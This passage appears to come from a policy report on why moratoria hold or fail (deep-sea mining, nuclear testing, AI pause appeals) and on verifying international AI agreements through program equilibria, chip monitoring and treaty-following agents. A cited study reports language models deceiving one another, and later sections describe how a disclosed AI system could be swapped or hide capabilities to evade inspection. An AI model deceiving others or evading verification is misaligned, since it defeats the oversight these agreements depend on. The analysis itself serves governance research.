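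No state has tried to cool the whole planet, so the restraint has not yet been seriously tested. Other governments would notice an attempt, since even a plan that Dreiman and Green describe as gradual would begin with 4,000 flights a year. Stopping the offender could be dangerous, though, because suddenly ending a large programme that had masked years of warming would make temperatures rise quickly, an effect scientists call termination shock. Even states that had opposed a breach might therefore want it to continue once it had lasted long enough.

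### Deep-sea mining

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of humankind, and the International Seabed Authority regulates all mining there. The Authority has not authorised any commercial mining, and negotiations on mining rules will continue into 2027, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

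The Authority's members have never agreed on a moratorium. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause, while others wanted to finish the rules and start mining (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). The Authority's 36-member Council needs consensus to adopt the rules, so countries that want a pause can have one in practice for as long as the text stays unfinished. Many companies with exploration contracts have spent much less than they had planned, and they blame the lack of rules.

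The United States never joined the convention, so it has no vote to lose. If it does join, Italy will give up its new Council seat. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a little-used American law from 1980. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied under that law through its American subsidiary. The head of the Authority, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that mining without the Authority's consent would violate international law.

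At the July meeting, the United States replied that the applications met its legal requirements and that it had not approved any. By the end of September, however, the US ocean agency, NOAA, had certified the company's exploration application, a step that comes before a licence. Two conservation groups sued, saying the agency had not released the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

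The United States has gone further in its own waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. On 19 November it held its first auction of deep-sea mineral leases, off American Samoa, even though a judge had just thrown out the fisheries agency's approval of the sale (The Northern Miner, *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific*, 2026). One company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). That is about 19 cents an acre, so even the bidder may think the minerals are unlikely to pay off.

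As of early December 2026, nobody has begun commercial mining of the international seabed, but the threat of a breach is already straining the Authority. In January it asked its 21 exploration contractors about anything that might put them in breach of their obligations. Two of them, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, called the inquiry unlawful and went to an international tribunal in May. These were the first contentious cases before the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). In July the chamber told the Authority to explain its procedures and both sides not to aggravate the dispute. The environmental group Greenpeace says the American application included data that the two contractors collected under the Authority's contracts.

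The members also considered asking the chamber for an opinion on the legal consequences of mining outside the convention. Russia supported the request, and China did so in principle. Tonga thought it might be too soon, and Brazil thought the draft needed more discussion. Without consensus, they postponed the question until 2027. The consensus rule has helped to delay the mining companies, but it has also made it hard for the members to respond to a state that goes ahead on its own.

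American officials want secure supplies of minerals, so this is more a conflict of interests than a misjudgement by one well-meaning actor. Other countries could still copy the breach, as they could copy a misjudgement. Earth Negotiations Bulletin quotes participants who feared that this would lead to overlapping claims and a race to lower environmental standards.

### Nuclear testing

The first moratorium on nuclear testing failed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing in late 1958 without signing an agreement. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months had set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

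A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground. After the Cold War, Russia, the United States, Britain and France all paused testing. France resumed in 1995 with a last series of tests, despite worldwide protests, and China kept testing until July 1996.

Negotiators in Geneva drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, so India was able to block the final text. Supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by vote, so India could no longer block it alone. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) calls this an unusual end to such negotiations.

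The treaty contains a second veto that its supporters could not avoid. Each of 44 named states with nuclear reactors must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. If ratifying were worth +1 and each state judged it as accurately as one of the five powers in the running example, all 44 would approve in only about one case in 2,000.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are currently missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Elsewhere support is nearly universal, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports 179 ratifications.

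The restraint has been strong even without legal force. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty and have carried out about ten since, all of them by the three states that never signed. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan tested in response within three weeks. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. These tests helped the three countries develop weapons and brought sanctions on them, but none of the five older nuclear powers went back to open testing.

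That restraint is now in doubt. In October 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear at the time whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile launches, and his officials did not settle the question (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

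As of late 2026, North Korea's 2017 test was the last confirmed nuclear explosion. On 30 September, the American nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links this to American allegations that China is testing in secret. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the United States was pressing for reciprocal visits to American and Chinese nuclear sites. The White House said that nuclear limits would come up when Trump met the leaders of Russia and China (Cook, 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*).

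The nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network is short of money (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026). This shortage could matter more than the missing ratifications, because a state that can't tell whether its rivals are testing may act on its suspicions.

Self-interest gives the United States some reason not to resume nuclear testing. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out about half of all nuclear tests and can use the data to simulate explosions, so it has less to learn from new tests than its rivals do.

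### Appeals and declarations on AI

The leading AI developers have never accepted a moratorium. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading lab paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company that year.

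In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable. The first signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but none of the heads of the leading AI companies.

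These conditions resemble those for geoengineering and genome editing, and like them, they do not specify who decides when they have been met. An eager developer could find enough experts to declare a consensus, much as He Jiankui found support in a report that did not endorse his experiment. The most optimistic actor would then be making the decision again. A named body with a fixed voting rule would solve this problem, provided that developers accepted its decision.

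On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a more modest pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

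If any of these had been willing to hold back only as long as the others did, the signers' promises would give it little reason to do so. The Paris Call could still be useful for sharing warnings, since an alert about a dangerous failure helps even if some developers never send one.

Diplomats have taken even longer over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision does not stop anyone from building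 or using such weapons in the meantime, whereas in Antarctica states had agreed to hold off mining while they negotiated.

### Why some restraints lasted

| Activity | Who could act alone | Form of the restraint | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories | Scientists' appeal, then agreed precautions | No known breach in seven months |
| Heritable genome editing | Hundreds of teams | Statements and national laws | One known offender, three children |
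| Antarctic mining | A few wealthy states | Treaty adopted by consensus | No open breach in 35 years |
| Geoengineering | Several states; anyone on a tiny scale | Nonbinding decision by consensus | Small private releases only |
| Deep-sea mining | A few states and companies | No mining until members agree on rules | No commercial mining; American permit pending |
| Nuclear explosions | About nine states | Voluntary pauses; treaty not in force | About ten tests since 1996 |

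Restraint has lasted best where few actors could carry out the activity, others could see a breach, and breaking it brought little gain. Antarctic mining, for example, would need ships, drilling rigs and years of work in full view, for a doubtful profit. Only a few states can test nuclear weapons, a large explosion is hard to hide, and the most experienced of those states have the least to learn from more tests. By contrast, many teams were capable of genome editing, and the breach stayed hidden until after the twins were born.

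A moratorium with few actors and visible breaches can still fail if the gain from breaking it is large. In 1961 there were only four nuclear powers and everyone could detect Soviet tests, but the Soviet Union resumed testing because its leaders wanted better weapons and a show of strength. Deep-sea mining also involves few actors and would be easy to see, but restraint weakened because the American government came to value the minerals more as it worried about depending on rivals for them.

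A moratorium on advanced AI would be harder to maintain than the moratoria that have lasted. Few developers can build the strongest systems, but outsiders can't easily see what happens inside a data centre, and each developer expects to gain a great deal from being ahead. Compliance might also have to be much stricter, because a ban on creating an AI system that nobody could control would fail completely the first time anyone broke it. The nuclear test ban has lasted despite about ten explosions, because one more test does not undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

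These lessons rest on very few cases, which were not chosen at random. Even if all six restraints in the table had held and were a fair sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The success rate also depends on how one counts cases. Nuclear testing is one success if one starts in 1996, but two failures and one success if one includes the pauses that ended in 1961 and 1995.

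Failed restraints are also easier to forget. At The Hague in 1899, governments banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. They renewed the ban in 1907, but several major powers stayed out, and Italian airmen were bombing Libya by 1911. Few people now remember that states once agreed not to bomb from the air.

Governments may also find it easiest to give up what they don't want. If nobody would have mined Antarctica anyway, 35 years without mining are little evidence that the ban would stop a country that had found a rich deposit. They are also little evidence that restraint can last for centuries where it must. If a ban had a 50% chance of lasting 35 years and the yearly risk stayed the same, it would have only about a 14% chance of lasting a century.

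## Verifiable commitment to a shared rule

A voting rule works only if the powers that lose the vote obey it. In the running example, majority voting cuts the risk of wrongful action from 57.8% to 3.1% because the one or two powers that wanted to act hold back. If each outvoted power ignores the result one time in ten, the risk rises to 9.9%, and if each ignores it half the time, the risk rises to 34.2%. Within a country, courts and police make the losers comply, but the powers have no such authority above them.

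A well-meaning power that trusted the others' judgement would usually obey the vote willingly. After losing a vote 4–1, it should still think the action good only if its own estimate is above 3.34. After a 3–2 loss, an estimate above 1.67 is enough. Real powers would probably disobey more often, because they trust their own analysts more than a rival's and may want a different outcome.

### Why retaliation comes too late

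In a long relationship, a government may obey a vote it dislikes because the other governments would stop cooperating if it didn't. Suppose their cooperation is worth 1 unit a year to a government that values each year 5% less than the one before. If it lost that cooperation from next year onwards, it would lose 19 units in present value, so it should not break the rule for a one-off gain of 10.

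This reasoning is much weaker for a single irreversible act. The others can withdraw their cooperation only after a breach, and by then the gene drive has already been released. Fear of retaliation may still deter a power beforehand, but some acts also remove the means to retaliate. A power that used a temporary lead in AI to seize most of the solar system's resources might no longer need anyone's cooperation, so losing it would do no harm. A sincerely optimistic power may not fear retaliation either, because it expects the others to change their minds once they see the benefits.

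The commitment therefore has to bind before anyone can act. One method is to hand the decision to an agent with instructions that nobody can revoke, an idea the economist Thomas Schelling explored in the 1950s. But a power that commits when its rivals haven't may lose out to them, so it will want to commit only if they do too.

### Promises that depend on other promises

Conditional promises can fail to settle what anyone will do when each depends on the other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two powers each promise to do whatever the other does, two outcomes fit, since both could obey the vote or both could ignore it.

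Each promise can instead depend on the wording of the other. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea for computer programs that make decisions for their owners. The owners submit their programs at the same time, and each program reads the others before choosing an action.

Suppose two powers each plan an irreversible project. Each thinks its own project is worth 2 and the other's −3. They have agreed that a project needs both votes, so each blocks the other's. The table shows what each power expects to gain from obeying or ignoring the vote, with power A's figure first.

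| | B obeys | B ignores the vote |
|---|---|---|
| A obeys | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| A ignores the vote | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A and B each gain 2 by ignoring the vote, whatever the other does. Both therefore go ahead and end up with −1, although both would prefer 0.

Now each power submits a program to control its project. One such program follows the vote if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise carries out the project. If both powers submit this program, both follow the vote and get 0. If A submits anything else, B's program detects the mismatch and carries out B's project. A then gets −1 if its own program ignores the vote and −3 if it follows the vote, so A can't gain by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

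Kalai and colleagues proved that two players with a rich enough set of conditional commitments can reach any combination of payoffs the game allows, provided each receives at least the payoff it could secure if the other tried to minimize that payoff. Each player can still choose to play without committing.

The result even covers games in which one side has to give way. In one example, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The players can commit to a fair lottery over who relinquishes, which gives each 5 on average. To run it without a trusted third party, each player picks heads or tails, and the first player wins if the picks match. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't change the odds.

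However, the proviso about what each player can secure alone seriously limits the use of commitments against the curse. The nation that wants 10 units of cooling can get exactly that by acting alone, and nobody can undo it. If it cares about nothing else that the others control, they cannot offer it anything better through a conditional promise. The two powers in the example can reach a deal because each wants the other to drop a project. A rule that covers many decisions is therefore easier to sustain than a rule about one, since a power that loses one vote may need the others to respect a later one.

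The threat in the example is also a bad one to use in practice, because a mismatch causes the damage the rule is meant to prevent. Powers would do better to threaten something reversible, such as cutting off trade. In the example, any penalty worth more than 2 would be enough, and it could start as soon as a program found the mismatch, before anyone had carried out a project.

### Programs that tolerate differences

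Requiring an exact copy is fragile because one extra space would make the match fail, as the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview, Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Powers that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce the same text.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates outright, which here means obeying the vote, with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it, and does the same. The 5% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, and the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain obeys the vote, so each earlier one does too. A power that instead submitted a program that always ignored the vote would average −0.85 in the two-power example, compared with 0 for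 obeying.

This version may never finish running with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that when each program simulates two others, new simulations start faster than the small chance of stopping can end them. With five powers, the simulations multiply even faster. The programs can avoid this by all using the same random numbers, so that every chain of simulations stops at the same depth.

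Each program could instead search for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. Two such programs can find the proof and cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Oesterheld doubts that people could prove much about the programs they would use in practice.

A power may also refuse to let others read its program because the program would reveal other information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries on the verge of war over territory. One could get a fair settlement by proving that its army is strong, but inspectors would also discover which of its two sites is weak. Suppose its rival would gain 1 from a sneak attack on the weak site and lose 2 from an attack on the other. The rival won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.5 on average, but it would attack after an inspection.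 The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two may fight a war that a settlement would have avoided.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each party commit to revealing its secrets only to parties that have made a matching commitment, so that nobody can exploit those secrets. In principle, powers could use this to share evidence before a vote. However, the proof assumes that nobody can reveal false information, and they wrote that the systems of the time lacked these abilities.

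All of these schemes require each side to have good information about the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that research on program equilibrium usually assumes that both players can read each other's code without spending resources. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues found in prisoner's dilemma experiments that programs could sustain less cooperation when they had only partial information about each other.

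Even full access does not guarantee a good result. In the two-power example, two programs that always ignore the vote also form an equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports both cooperation and deception in experiments where language models could read each other's programs.

### What the others would have to check

A power that leaves its decisions to AI could come closer to Tennenholtz's model than a human government can, because others could in principle copy and study the system that decides. They would still have to verify that this system actually makes the decisions, since the power could disclose a trustworthy system and let a different one, or a human commander, decide instead. To rule this out, the disclosed system would need physical control over the action, for instance by holding a code needed to start the equipment.

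The others would also need to know that the system would obey after losing a vote. Its file contains billions of numbers that nobody can easily read as rules, and good behaviour in tests may not carry over to a decision it has never faced. They would then have to rule out hidden capabilities and a second system elsewhere. Since a power could replace or retrain a compliant system the day after an inspection, the checks would have to continue as long as the action remained possible.

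Small doubts about each of these add up. Suppose inspectors can be 95% sure of each of the four for each of the five powers, and that these doubts are independent. Each power then has an 18.5% chance of being able to evade the vote. If every outvoted supporter that can evade the vote does so, the risk of wrongful action is 15.5%, about the same as if a single power had decided for everyone.

Actions that are slow and easy to observe need much less of this checking. Cooling the planet would take thousands of flights, so rivals could watch the airfields instead of inspecting the software, and would have time to respond. They would have no such warning if someone published the design of a virus.

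### How far verification has come

Most recent work on verification concerns limits on AI development. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into checking what a state declares and checking that it has left nothing out. They describe six largely independent methods for overseeing projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

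| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Unsolved technical problems; analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
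| Interviews with staff | Depend on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | More adversarial; third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think all six methods could eventually work, but they expect states could get around the three technical ones until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The three that rely on people could provide some assurance, though nobody knows how much, with relatively little preparation.

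Some simpler measures may be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate joint monitoring of the equipment that enters and leaves data centres as highly feasible within two years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short, timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving an AI cluster, so that the owner could later show that its declared work accounts for all of that data. This could help reveal whether someone had secretly replaced a system, but the proposal explicitly excludes computers that a state has not declared.

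Inspectors could also check randomly chosen chips for tampering, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests. If someone had tampered with 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one tampered chip 95% of the time. The difficulty may be getting access to the sites. Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead.

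Finding hidden data centres is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure their size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Satellites can generally spot a site with the power of about 10,000 H100s because its cooling equipment is unusually large. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning. If the owner tries to hide it, even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work.

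These estimates rest on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. However, Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone detected a violation. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that nobody had seriously investigated how easy it would be to detect data centres hidden under the sea.

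Research leaves even fewer traces than large data centres. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. AI systems that do research could make detection harder still, because they are easy to copy and have no colleagues who might talk. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips, so the most ambitious projects would be easier to notice.

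Scher lists 28 measures that might help enforce limits on research, including sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers, and says that some are not ready to use. Others have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, though none has ever done so.

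### AI systems that follow treaties

States could also build the rule into the AI systems that would carry out the action. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that follow a state's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If the treaty required states to respect the vote, such an agent would refuse an order to act after its state had lost. Rivals might then be able to monitor the state less intrusively, because they could check the agent once and then make sure it stayed in place, instead of watching everything the state did.

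The proposal would provide a verifiable commitment only if it proves "technically and legally feasible". It covers agents deployed by states but not those of private companies, although companies build the strongest systems. The broader field is also young. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI a "plausibly desirable form of AI technology".

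An agent's refusal stops a state only if the state can't do without the agent. If human pilots can fly the aircraft, for example, the government can ignore the software's refusal. Treaty-following agents would therefore constrain states more as those states came to depend on AI. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that because states and companies act only through agents, others will be reluctant to make agreements for the period after AGI with a state or company that can't show its AI agents will carry them out.

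A treaty of this kind would probably release each power from its duties if another broke them. That makes it easier to sign but leaves it vulnerable to false alarms. If each of five powers monitors the other four, there are 20 checks in all. If each check has a 1% chance per year of wrongly reporting a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18% in a year and 87% in a decade. An agent that dropped all restraint at the first alarm would be dangerous. The treaty should require an inspection first and prohibit irreversible acts until it is complete, even though this gives a real cheat more time.

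### Agreeing before positions are known

A power that expects to lose under a rule has little reason to accept it, so powers should agree on the rule early. In a footnote, Weitzman suggests settling the required majority for geoengineering at a convention held well before anyone threatens to attempt it, when countries might still be behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own interests.

In the five-nation cooling example, suppose excess is three times as bad as shortfall and each nation is equally likely to turn out to have any of the five ideals. Before learning its ideal, each nation expects to lose 4.05 if nations can act alone but 0.85 under the three-quarters rule, so all five should sign. Once they know their ideals, the nation that wants 10 will stay out unless the others compensate it.

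Timing matters less when the parties disagree about estimates. Suppose a power in the running example already has a favourable estimate and can either act alone or accept a binding majority vote. It should prefer the vote unless its estimate is above about 2.1, because the others may stop it from making a mistake. This assumes that the power regards the others' judgement as equal to its own.

Early agreement also has drawbacks, because nobody yet knows which actions the rule will have to cover and the technical checks are not ready. Powers could agree now on the quota, who votes and the right to inspect, and let the rule take effect once the checks work. But by then, a power that expected to lose would have a reason to keep finding fault with the checks. Weitzman also notes that there are very few precedents for binding international votes of any kind.

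### Holdouts and newcomers

Some powers may want to vote without being bound by the result, like the fifth nation in Bostrom and colleagues' geoengineering example. If the nations had to disclose their programs, the other four would see before the vote that the fifth's program lacked an instruction to obey the result.

If the fifth nation refuses to join, the other four would have to decide whether to keep the pact without it. If they stay committed to one another, the risk of wrongful action is 17.0%. If the pact lapses whenever anyone refuses to join, the risk returns to 57.8%. An all-or-nothing pact puts more pressure on the fifth nation to join, because it would also suffer from the others' mistakes. But even if the fifth would never join a pact that survived without it, the all-or-nothing version lowers the overall risk only if the chance that it persuades the fifth to join is above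 about three in four.

A pact among today's powers also leaves out those that gain the capability later. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that dangerous AI may need less and less computing power, which would let more actors break a limit on it. Suppose the original five obey their majority vote, but newcomers can act alone. One newcomer raises the risk of wrongful action from 3.1% to 18.5%, and four raise it to 51.4%. If those four joined and all nine obeyed a majority vote, the risk would fall to 0.7%.

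Newcomers would already know what they wanted when they joined, and some would have developed the capability because they favoured the action. Members would therefore do better to recruit them before they developed it, and to offer something in return. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, or the machines and memory needed to produce them. Members could supply those chips only to states that accepted the rule and kept the chips in monitored data centres. This would give members little influence over a newcomer that already owned enough chips to do what it wanted.
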